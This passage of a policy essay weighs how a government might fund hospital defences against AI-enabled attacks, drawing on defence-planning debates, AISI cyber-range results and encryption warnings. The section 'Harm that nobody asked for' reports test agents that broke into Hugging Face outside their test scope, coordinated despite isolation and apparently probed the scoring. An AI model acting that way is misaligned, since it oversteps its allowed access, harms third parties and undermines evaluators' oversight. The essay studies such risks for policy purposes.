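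A capability-based plan can also fail, because it covers only the methods of attack that planners thought of. Offline backups, for example, do not help against an intruder who copies patients' records and threatens to publish them. Officials who leave theft off their list have made much the same mistake as officials who prepare for the wrong group. Still, listing methods of attack is easier than guessing which group will use one next.

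The list matters more when the source of harm is an AI agent doing an ordinary task, because there is no hostile group for the police to study. Officials can still ask what the agent could do with the access it has, such as deleting records or locking doctors out of their accounts, and prepare the hospital for that. This way of choosing defences doesn't depend on capability thresholds, which use tests of AI models to decide when to act.

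### Surprise and slow procurement

The best evidence for starting from capabilities is how often planners have named the wrong enemy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) describes Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defence secretary in March 1989. He and the senators discussed possible threats, but nobody mentioned Iraq, which invaded Kuwait the following year. The conflict in Kosovo, the attacks of 11 September and the Iraqi insurgency also surprised planners.

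Slow procurement makes these mistakes worse. Cheney fought Iraq with weapons such as the F-117 stealth fighter, and he later thanked Harold Brown, the defence secretary of the late 1970s, for starting the programmes behind them. Leaders fight with weapons bought by predecessors who couldn't know who the enemy would be. Hospitals have the same problem. If replacing their old systems takes four years, the ransomware group they planned against may have broken up before the work is finished.

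Both sides, however, cite the Gulf War as evidence. In *Capabilities-Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), an essay for USNI News, the US Naval Institute's news site, Michael Pietrucha argues that threat-based planning produced the army that defeated Iraq. That army followed AirLand Battle, a doctrine the US Army had designed for fighting the Soviet Union in central Europe. He seems to be right. The war shows that planning for one enemy can prepare an army for others if that enemy is demanding enough.

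Planning against any single attacker would not prepare a hospital for all the others. The intelligence service of a powerful state is the obvious candidate, but it might want to read records quietly for years. A hospital that is good at catching spies could still be helpless when criminals encrypt its files.

### Goss's menu for homeland security

In *Building a Contingency Menu*, Goss (2005) applied capability-based planning to attacks by terrorists, who adapt to the defences they see. Goss, an American army officer who had worked on homeland defence, had seen the alternatives go badly. In 2002 the Pentagon ran exercises to decide which agency would do what in an attack. The participants couldn't agree on which attacks were likely, so they chose nine very broad scenarios, such as "attack on a port", and then spent their time arguing about those.

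Goss would have planners replace the question "who is the threat?" with "what could the threat do?" If someone might use a truck bomb, it makes little difference to the people guarding a building which group rented the truck. His procedure has four steps:

1. Planners take one type of attack and line up its possible forms from least to most severe.
2. Intelligence analysts mark the form they consider most likely.
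3. For each form, planners write down what the defenders would need to be able to do and what it would cost, counting shared equipment only once.
4. Senior officials draw a line. They pay for everything below it and keep unfunded contingency plans for the rest.

Attacks on hospitals might range from a stolen password, to scrambled files at one hospital, to an unknown flaw that lets attackers into every hospital on the same day. A minister could see how much it costs to defend against each more serious attack and decide where to stop. To deal with a gap later, officials can buy more defence, try to weaken the attackers, or openly accept the risk.

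This version of the method is the most usable for a finance ministry because it produces a list of prices. Planners still need intelligence about likely attackers to judge where the most probable attack lies on the scale. Goss also concedes that defenders need specific warning to know where and when to act. The need for warning is a bigger problem for police with thousands of buildings to guard than for hospitals, which can keep backups everywhere.

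A less obvious weakness is the assumption that preparing for a severe attack also covers milder ones. Goss reasons that defences against several truck bombs will also stop one. That is fair for truck bombs, but a hospital that can rebuild its entire network may still not notice one dishonest employee copying files. Cold War planners made the same assumption on a larger scale when they expected forces able to fight the Soviet Union to handle smaller threats. Planners have to check the assumption separately for each type of attack.

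### Objections and replies

One objection to capability-based planning is that it gives planners no point at which to stop. Johnson (2022) argues in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I* that no weapon is ever good enough if the enemy could be anyone, decades from now, with the best technology anyone might invent. He gives the example of a missile with a thousand-mile range. Fired from NATO territory, it could hit Moscow, which might be more range than is wise because Russia could see it as a strategic threat, but fired from Guam, it could not reach China. Planners who don't specify a place and an enemy can only ask for more range and more missiles.

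Davis partly answers Johnson's fear that capability-based planning is open-ended. His definition includes a limited budget, and he gives cases in which the Pentagon limited a capability. It keeps enough capacity to drop a brigade by parachute but not a division, because planners struggled to think of situations that called for the larger drop and the cost was high. However, the planners found that limit by imagining particular wars, which is what Johnson says they should do. The hospital plan has a firmer limit because it depends on what patients need. If patients are safe as long as records return within 24 hours, the hospital doesn't need to pay for recovery within one hour, however skilled the attackers become. That limit applies to recovery, but trying to keep every intruder out would be as open-ended as Johnson fears.

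Pietrucha's main objection is that planners who ignore the enemy's identity also ignore its aims, its geography and what might deter it. A short-range stealth fighter would have been excellent in Europe in 1990, where there were plenty of protected airfields. It is much less useful against China, because the distances are enormous and the only suitable base, Okinawa, is exposed to Chinese missiles. Pietrucha adds that American technology had failed to deter al-Qaeda, Russia or North Korea, among others.

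The fighter example is a convincing argument against planning that ignores geography, but Davis doesn't ignore it. His list of worries includes a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and he tells planners to vary terrain, bases and enemy strategy. Pietrucha's list of failures doesn't show that threat-based planning would have deterred the same enemies, and Iraq invaded Kuwait while the Pentagon was still planning that way. Pietrucha is right, though, that motives matter. A government ban on hospitals paying ransoms might discourage extortionists, but it wouldn't affect a saboteur who doesn't want money.

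Others suspect that leaving the enemy vague suits people who already know what they want to buy. Sharon Burke, a former Pentagon official whom Pietrucha quotes, joked that "capability-based planning" meant nobody knew who the enemy was but they "wanted really big weapons programs, anyway". Almost any purchase can be defended this way, because it gives defenders some capability that might be useful one day. But naming an enemy doesn't prevent unjustified spending either. Davis reports that planners in the 1990s assumed larger Iraqi and North Korean forces than seemed likely to exist, which is close to threat inflation. A better safeguard is to write down the standard before anyone proposes a product. If the hospitals must restore their records within 24 hours, a supplier has to show that its equipment would let them do so, and a cheaper drill might work just as well.

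Planners also have to persuade people to pay. The editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine cites James Mattis, then a Marine Corps general, who suggested that the Pentagon had perhaps lost public support when it stopped talking about threats. It also cites the columnist Ralph Peters, who compared the Pentagon's leaders to people who find their house on fire and buy flood insurance. By contrast, Taliaferro and colleagues write that defence ministries turned to capability-based planning partly because they already found it harder to justify their budgets without a single unifying enemy, and needed logic and evidence to support their requests.

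Neither side has measured how naming a threat affects legislators. Mattis is probably right that it is easier to raise money against a named danger, and Pietrucha notes that the US Army won over Congress and the public to AirLand Battle, a plan aimed at the Soviet Union. But money raised by naming a ransomware group may disappear when the police arrest its members, even though hospitals' computers are still just as easy to break into. And when a threat is diffuse, a minister can't honestly name a specific enemy.

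### The return of named enemies

The Pentagon began to move back towards threat-based planning under Robert Gates, defence secretary from 2006. With wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, he wanted to plan for what he called "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries". By 2009, planners relied heavily on scenarios about specific countries. Gates planned to add about 20,000 soldiers, while the Air Force moved towards drones and propeller-driven aircraft for smaller wars. The magazine warned that dangers officials could measure might be crowding out distant ones they couldn't, and recommended combining threat-based and capability-based planning.

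Pietrucha went further in 2015, naming China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the only hostile countries worth planning against and calling for a separate strategy for each. Johnson made a narrower case in 2022, by which time the Pentagon had presidential guidance to deter China and Russia. He accepts that capability-based planning was unavoidable after the Soviet collapse, when there was no comparable enemy, and that it led to useful research. But he objects that the Pentagon kept using it after the enemies were known.

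Johnson's argument is more useful for AI because it makes the choice of method depend on what planners know. A government that has good evidence about a particular group that attacks hospitals should use that evidence. But when the threat is an AI-assisted attacker nobody has identified, or an AI agent that causes damage by accident, the government is in the same position as the Pentagon in the 1990s, and by Johnson's reasoning it has to start from capabilities.

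### Whether the two methods really differ

Some defence analysts think the debate rests on a misunderstanding. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, a 2017 commentary from a Washington research institute, calls it "largely false" because planners who start from capabilities still have to assess threats, and differ from threat-based planners only in how many they consider. It attributes part of the confusion to poor wording in the 2001 review. Davis had already called the contrast with threat-based planning a "red herring", since nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year to insure against the mere possibility of a threat. He objected to relying on one or two fixed scenarios. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) likewise faults the older analysis more for its single scenarios than for its use of threats.

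The hospital example supports this to some extent. Each plan improves when officials borrow from the other. Those preparing for any attacker would get most of their list of methods from groups the police already know about, while those preparing for the named group should allow for it changing its methods.

Even so, the two plans in the table had different prices and tests, and would end for different reasons. If the group disbanded, the case for the £15 million plan would weaken at once, but the case for the £60 million plan would barely change. Part of the argument in CSIS's commentary also depends on a narrow definition. The commentary defines threat-based planning as the study of only two specific threats, then says that nobody recommends this any more. Five years later, Johnson called for a return to a "threat-based approach" built around two countries.

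The remaining disagreement, and the one worth having according to the commentary, is about how to divide money between dangers that are already visible and ones that may come later. Procurement times offer a rough guide. The hospitals can install email filters in weeks and replace them when the group changes its methods, so it makes sense to choose filters with that group in mind. A divided network takes years to build and has to last for many more, and by then the attackers will probably be people or AI systems that nobody in the ministry has heard of.

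## What AI systems can do as a reason to spend

Tests of AI models give a ministry some idea of what unknown attackers will be able to do. If a model can take over a company's network by itself in a test, anyone who gets hold of it can try the same on a hospital, including people the police don't know about. On this view, the ministry can spend before it identifies an attacker, but it needs evidence that an AI system can do something dangerous and that this ability will spread faster than a defence can be built.

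This argument is about the capabilities of AI systems, and unlike in capability-based planning, spending begins only after a test result. The argument also assumes that someone intends to cause harm. That is reasonable for extortion, since criminals already attack hospitals for money and some of them will use any tool that makes it easier. It is a much bigger assumption for an engineered pandemic, which few people would want to start.

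### From test to safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability in an AI system that triggers agreed safeguards or spending. It works roughly like this:

1. Testers pick an ability that would make some harm much easier, and a task to stand in for it, such as taking over a simulated company network.
2. They fix the score that counts as reaching the threshold.
3. They test each new model, ideally before its release, with good tools and with its refusals switched off.
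4. If a model reaches the score, people carry out measures they agreed on beforehand. A developer might limit the model to vetted customers or guard it better against theft.

Governments could use the same mechanism to release public money. Parliament might approve the £60 million hospital plan in advance but bar the ministry from spending any of the money until a government laboratory reports that a model has taken over the simulated network in at least half of its attempts. Legislators could then debate the price calmly, and the spending would not have to wait for an attack. The drawback is that a single test report would release £60 million, so companies that sell network equipment would have a financial interest in how the laboratory runs the test.

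Deciding where to set the threshold is much harder. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. They think risk thresholds are more principled, because people care about capabilities only for the harm they might lead to. But risk is hard to estimate reliably, so they recommend that developers set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

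Suppose the ministry will accept a 1% chance each year that an AI-assisted attack paralyses the hospital system, and expects 20 serious attempts a year once criminals can download a suitable model. Each attempt can then have at most a 0.05% chance of success, and the threshold should be the test score that corresponds to that chance. If the ministry instead chose "half of the model's attempts" because it was a round number, it would not know whether the threshold was too strict or too lax.

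Nobody knows which score corresponds to 0.05%, and the figure of 20 attempts is a guess about intent, which the ministry had hoped to avoid estimating. Officials who set capability thresholds therefore still have to estimate risk, but they do it once, in public, before a frightening result arrives. This makes it harder for a developer or a minister to dismiss the result afterwards.

### The AI Security Institute's cyber tests

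The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most advanced models, often before their release. One of its main tests is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, experts planted a chain of weaknesses in the network, and a model that starts with a foothold inside has to get through 32 steps to complete the attack. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

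In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the network "The Last Ones". In AISI's tests that month, it could not complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which is built around industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

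Ten attempts are very few for a decision about £60 million. A model that finishes six times out of ten could have a true success rate between about 26% and 88%, and one that finishes three times could have a rate between about 7% and 65%. With a threshold of half, luck might decide whether the hospitals got their money. The two versions of Mythos also show that the result of a single test at release may not hold after an update.

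AISI also tracks the length of task that models can manage, measured by how long a human expert would take. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. That estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. Data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the same thing for software tasks in general, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did better than either of AISI's trends predicted.

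AISI's test is now too easy to measure how much better the models are. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process per task. AISI doesn't know whether the two models began a faster trend or were a one-off jump.

In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder company network, with stronger security and no planted route in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

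| Simulated network | Design | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Company network, planted weaknesses, no defenders | Newer Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control systems, no defenders | Newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network, automated protection on the machines, no planted route, no human defenders | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol never |

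According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy cybersecurity test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

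The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching. One of the protections built into Windows was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines in front of them. But AISI considers the results a minimum, and thinks a bigger budget or a human helper could improve them.

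Tests on real products also show models improving, though less dramatically. The security company Irregular has models attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on challenges it rates as hard rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of Zero Energy. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. If so, a hospital with outdated computers and nobody watching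 the network at night would probably be easier to break into than the simulation.

Haigh advised disconnecting systems that don't need to be online, fixing flaws within hours, keeping tested backups and disconnecting old equipment that nobody can repair. He acknowledged that only the urgency is new. The test results are therefore more useful for deciding when to spend than what to buy.

### Defences that arrive too late

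New abilities usually appear first in models that a few companies keep on their own computers, where they can watch for misuse and ban customers. Similar abilities later appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers can't withdraw these models, and users can remove their safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time before open-weight models catch up an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that governments can't stop abilities from spreading for long, because the abilities keep getting cheaper to reproduce, and should use the buffer to prepare.

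AISI has measured the buffer for cyberattacks, meaning how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

Suppose the ministry needs two years to divide the hospitals' networks and replace their oldest machines, and starts on the day a dangerous frontier model appears. An open model of similar ability follows four to seven months later, so the ministry finishes 17 to 20 months too late. To finish on time, it would have had to start that long before the frontier model appeared.

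The threshold for starting a slow defence therefore has to be well below the ability that worries people. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 12 to 19 in 17 to 20 months. A ministry worried about attacks that would take an expert 20 hours should then begin when models can manage tasks of between one hour and an hour and forty minutes. In November 2025, AISI believed the doubling time was eight months. A ministry using that rate would have waited until models could manage tasks of about four hours, and would have finished seven or eight months late if the true doubling time was 4.7 months.

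This calculation assumes the trend is certain to continue, which AISI itself warns against. It also shows a problem with capability thresholds, which were attractive because they let the ministry act on something testers had demonstrated. A model that manages one-hour tasks isn't the danger the hospitals are preparing for, so spending at that point depends on a forecast that the 20-hour model will follow. Funding for defences that take longer to build must rely more on such forecasts and less on demonstrated ability.

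The buffer may also be longer than 4 to 7 months for the most dangerous abilities. AISI's comparison matched open models with closed ones from before Mythos, and the best open model, GLM-5.2, got only about a third of the way through The Last Ones. AISI says it can't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos made. In a joint statement in June 2026, however, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said they expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year. According to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, they cited no classified evidence for this.

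Upgrades that finish late can still help. If the ministry upgrades the hospitals one at a time, a quarter of them might be safe by month six. Much of Haigh's advice also takes weeks rather than years to carry out. The sensible way to use a short buffer is to have the quick measures ready and to start the slow ones earlier, on weaker evidence. During the buffer, defenders can also use the most capable models to find flaws in their own systems before criminals have models as good.

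### Novices in a laboratory

Cyber tests are fairly close to the harm they stand for, because a model that takes over a simulated network does much of what a real intruder does. Tests of biology knowledge are further from the harm. AISI reports that models have far surpassed people with PhDs at answering biology questions, on which the human experts scored 38%, but making a pathogen also requires working by hand with living material that often dies for no obvious reason.

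The best evidence on how much AI helps novices with the laboratory work of producing a virus comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resembled that work. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the completion rate. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but this may have been chance.

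With so few successes, the trial can rule out only very large effects. A rough calculation from four successes against five suggests that AI could have nearly tripled a novice's chance of finishing or cut it by more than three-quarters. The result therefore doesn't prove that the models were useless. But about 19 in 20 novices failed with the models' help, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot in 2025 could turn an ordinary person into a bioweapons maker. The trial offers no evidence about trained biologists, who can already do the hands-on work and might need help with something else.

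The trial also shows the danger of choosing the wrong threshold. If the ministry had tied its biological defence money to AI models beating experts on biology questions, it would have spent that money because of an ability that made no visible difference in the laboratory. A trial like this one would be a much better trigger, but it takes months to run and publish, and developers had released more capable models by the time the results appeared in 2026. Officials have to choose between a quick test that is weakly linked to harm and a slower, more strongly linked one whose results will nearly always describe models that newer ones have overtaken.

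So the trial weakens the argument that what novices could do with mid-2025 models justifies urgent spending. It doesn't settle the ministry's choice about DNA-order screening, because screening would also catch customers who need no help from AI.

### Harm that nobody asked for

All of this assumes that a person decides to misuse a model. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other people. Hugging Face wasn't supposed to be part of the test. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

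Evaluators had already tested what such agents could do, and the incident is evidence about how likely they are to do it. The victim was a real company, and no criminal was involved. Before the incident, a sceptic could say that models misbehaved only in artificial situations that researchers had built to tempt them.

The incident shows that the agents' propensity to attack isn't zero, but little about how large it is. Dividing 700 by 1,200 to get a propensity of 58% would be a mistake, because the agents were exchanging messages and their attacks were closer to one decision that spread than to 700 separate decisions. To get a useful rate, evaluators would also need to know how many similar tests ended without an attack.

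The timing of defences depends heavily on whether the harm comes from the developer's own agents. The adaptation buffer exists because abilities take months to get from a developer's computers to the public. When the developer's own agents cause the harm, there is no buffer, because the danger begins on the first day somebody runs the model, possibly long before its release. Developers therefore need isolation and monitoring in place before they test a model's hacking abilities, and cannot wait for the test results before deciding whether to pay for these defences.

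### Warnings about encryption

In December 2026, the US government urged a very large defensive effort because of what AI systems had reportedly done. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Experts have long expected sufficiently powerful quantum computers to break common methods such as RSA, which protects much of the internet. Governments have therefore asked organisations to move to "post-quantum" methods, which should withstand quantum computers too.

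On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in a joint statement.

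The agencies' argument was about lead time. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* summarises their aim as strengthening the country's systems before criminals and hostile states have the same AI. The argument suits encryption unusually well because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. If a hospital needs four years to change its encryption, and its patients' records have to stay private for 20 years, the old encryption must protect the records sent just before the change until year 24. Better encryption afterwards can't protect records that an attacker has already copied.

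What the AI had done is less clear. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published papers containing results that its unreleased models had found. According to Anthropic's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), the main result is a theoretically faster way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two encryption standards. The method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and is far slower than existing methods for keys of realistic size.

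These papers are an odd reason to hurry, because they concern ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two post-quantum standards that the government wants people to adopt. If anything, the result is a small reason to doubt the new methods, and it doesn't weaken RSA. The agencies may have had something else in mind, since they referred to several companies and the NSA's guidance left the two standards unchanged. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and couldn't yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

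The public is therefore being asked to act on an ability it can't examine. That is a weaker basis than AISI's tests, which came with a description of the network and a list of faults. Secrecy may be justified, since publishing a flaw helps attackers too, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a serious discovery from threat inflation. TechRadar's *'We're not doomed'* found some people panicking about a quantum breakthrough that hadn't happened and others dismissing it all as fear-mongering. The experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to act quickly.

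Their advice makes sense because the move to quantum-resistant encryption was already worthwhile. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at UC San Diego, pointed out that organisations that stopped now would be stuck with methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break far more easily. The United States had also set deadlines before the announcement. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, and Matishak and Martin report that the government's most important systems must change over by 2030 or 2031, depending on the type of encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives 2030 as the deadline for the entire federal transition.

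Only the cost of going faster, then, counts as spending on defence against AI, and the undisclosed discoveries have to justify only that cost, which could still be large. In *Big Tech's encryption alarm spurs reset calls amid rising AI security risks* (Das, 2026), an executive at an Indian bank said that companies would have to throw away a lot of hardware. Cloudflare decided the extra speed was worth paying for and brought its target forward from 2029 to 2027. The NCSC also wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised most others to take a "measured approach" and improve their general security. Spending on general security first is probably better for a hospital that still can't restore its records after an ordinary ransomware attack.

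## Paying for defences that help in many scenarios

Some people think the ministry can justify buying hospital backups without estimating the chance of an attack or waiting for a test of what an AI system can do, because backups would be useful in most of the futures the country might face. They only need to specify the defenders' capabilities. Capability-based planners also look at many scenarios, but they start from what an attacker might do. The case for backups also includes futures in which nobody attacks, so a defence's everyday benefits count in its favour.

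### What counts as resilience

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks from AI. That is wider than the usual meaning, which is the ability to absorb an attack or failure, keep working and recover. Their version adds measures that make a shock less likely or less severe in the first place, and later changes that leave society less exposed. They give examples of each:

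| Function | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | A second login check besides the password | Screening of DNA orders and customers |
| Absorb | Divided networks | Early-detection networks, contact tracing |
| Recover | Offline backups | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics |
| Adapt | Incident reports that others can learn from | Stronger international rules on biosecurity |

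Only some defences help in many scenarios. Offline backups work whatever destroyed the originals, but screening DNA synthesis orders does nothing against ransomware, or against somebody who steals a pathogen from a laboratory. A ministry that accepts any bid labelled "resilience" could end up funding a collection of narrow defences.

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well most of these measures work against AI-related harm, and they took their examples from older dangers. One example shows why defending a single organisation may not be enough. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work. Similarly, a hospital with excellent backups would still be disrupted if the ambulance service's computers were down.

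### "AI as Normal Technology"

Some of the strongest supporters of resilience doubt that AI will become superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They admit they could be wrong, and they don't expect experts to agree or to resolve the disagreement by estimating probabilities. So they recommend policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

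Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against phishing belong in email filters, web browsers and operating systems rather than in the AI model. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a persuasive email to a hospital's accounts department. The request doesn't show whether the email is for fraud or marketing, because the criminal leaves out the plan that makes it harmful. Developers who train models to refuse such requests will block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Defences outside the model also stop phishing emails that humans write, and the same kind of hardening would limit the damage from an AI system that acted against its users' wishes.

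They also think paying for defences needs less justification than restricting AI. A licence requirement for developers limits people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, whereas a grant for better networks doesn't. According to Stephen Downes, a commentator who disagrees with him, Kapoor has since developed the point, objecting to "extraordinary" interventions because they tend to act on predicted harms, restrict people who aren't directly responsible and bypass the normal processes of government. Spending on hospital backups acts on predicted harms but doesn't do the other two things. It still takes money from taxpayers, so it needs some justification.

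Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies. These include protecting the free press, funding research on AI risks and building early-warning systems. "Low regret" would be a fairer term, because a warning system costs money even if there is never anything to warn about.

The fourth group includes open releases of AI models, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That is good advice for measures a government can reverse, but a government can't reverse an open release.

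*AI as Normal Technology* predicted that harm would come mainly from the way organisations use AI, because a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 don't fit that prediction well, since they were still in a test. But the incident doesn't weaken the case for hardening, because better security at Hugging Face would probably have helped whether the intruder was a person or an AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the paper's picture of AI but accepts that its policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology can't safely slow work on its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. When both sides support the same defences, a ministry can buy them without first settling which side is right about AI.

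### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes superintelligence much more seriously. In *d/acc* (short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), Buterin (2025) argues for speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers, and that don't give more power to a central authority. He wants defences that work without anyone having to assume that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

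To decide what to build, Buterin asks how an AI might take over the world. It could hack our computers, create a plague, or persuade us to trust it or to distrust one another. Better computer security, protection against disease and tools for judging information would therefore help against a hostile AI, and against human attackers too.

He illustrates this with a story set in 2042, in which a virus that might have been five times worse than Covid fades within two months. Buildings already have heavy air filtering, and it is enough for 60% of people to wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive. The numbers are fictional, but filters do remove airborne viruses before anybody has identified the virus or found out whether somebody made it.

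Unlike air filters, AI tools that find flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, depending on who uses them first. Bengio and colleagues write that one such tool, Google's Big Sleep, reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting an undiscovered flaw in 2025, but they warn that similar tools could help attackers. They also cite a study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, because defenders can search their own systems and repair what they find before anyone attacks. That works for a company that can fix a flaw in hours, but a hospital that takes months would gain little from finding more flaws.

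### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, lets analysts test whether a defence is useful in many scenarios, which has so far been a matter of judgement. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as running the analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and search for the futures in which it fails, whereas they would usually predict the future and then choose the best plan for it.

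One of their examples is a water agency in southern California. In 2005 it had planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, without considering climate change. RAND helped it to reconsider:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they can't predict. The agency counted the plan as a failure if it cost at least 20% more than expected, including the cost of shortages.
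2. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under many different assumptions. RAND used 200 combinations of future climate, economic conditions and success in carrying out the plan.
3. They look for what the failures have in common. The plan failed in about 120 cases, and the main cause was a combination of three things: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less water soaking into the ground, and a bigger climate effect on imported water than expected.
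4. They change the plan, test it again and compare the improvement with the extra cost or difficulty. When RAND added a review every five years, with corrections if supply fell behind, failures dropped to about 30. The agency also chose more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which brought them down to 25.

The participants repeat these steps until they settle on a plan. According to Lempert and colleagues, even local people who doubted climate change supported the result. They only had to agree that the plan would work if a forecast turned out to be right, not that the forecast was right.

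A second case is closer to the ministry's problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the programme, and wanted to know if it saved taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities over thousands of model runs and found that the answer depended mostly on two of them, the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount Congress would pay afterwards to uninsured property owners. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and so concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that it saved money under most plausible assumptions, and Congress renewed it.

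This is RAND's account of its own method, and it doesn't show that the analysis changed any votes. The analysts also used probabilities. They took an insurance-risk company's estimate of the chance of a large attack and checked what happened if it was too high or too low. In the water case, they ranked plans by counting failures, which involves a judgement about likelihood because it gives all 200 cases the same weight.

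Lempert (2020) recommends robust decision making for problems that combine deep uncertainty, high complexity and many opportunities to hedge. The ministry's problem is uncertain and complex, and the ministry can hedge if it can divide its £100 million between bids. But it lacks a good model of the threat. Engineers can estimate how a dry decade would affect a reservoir, but nobody can estimate as reliably how a more capable AI system would affect hospitals. If analysts run a poor model 10,000 times, they will learn mostly about the model rather than the risk to hospitals.

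### A small example with regrets

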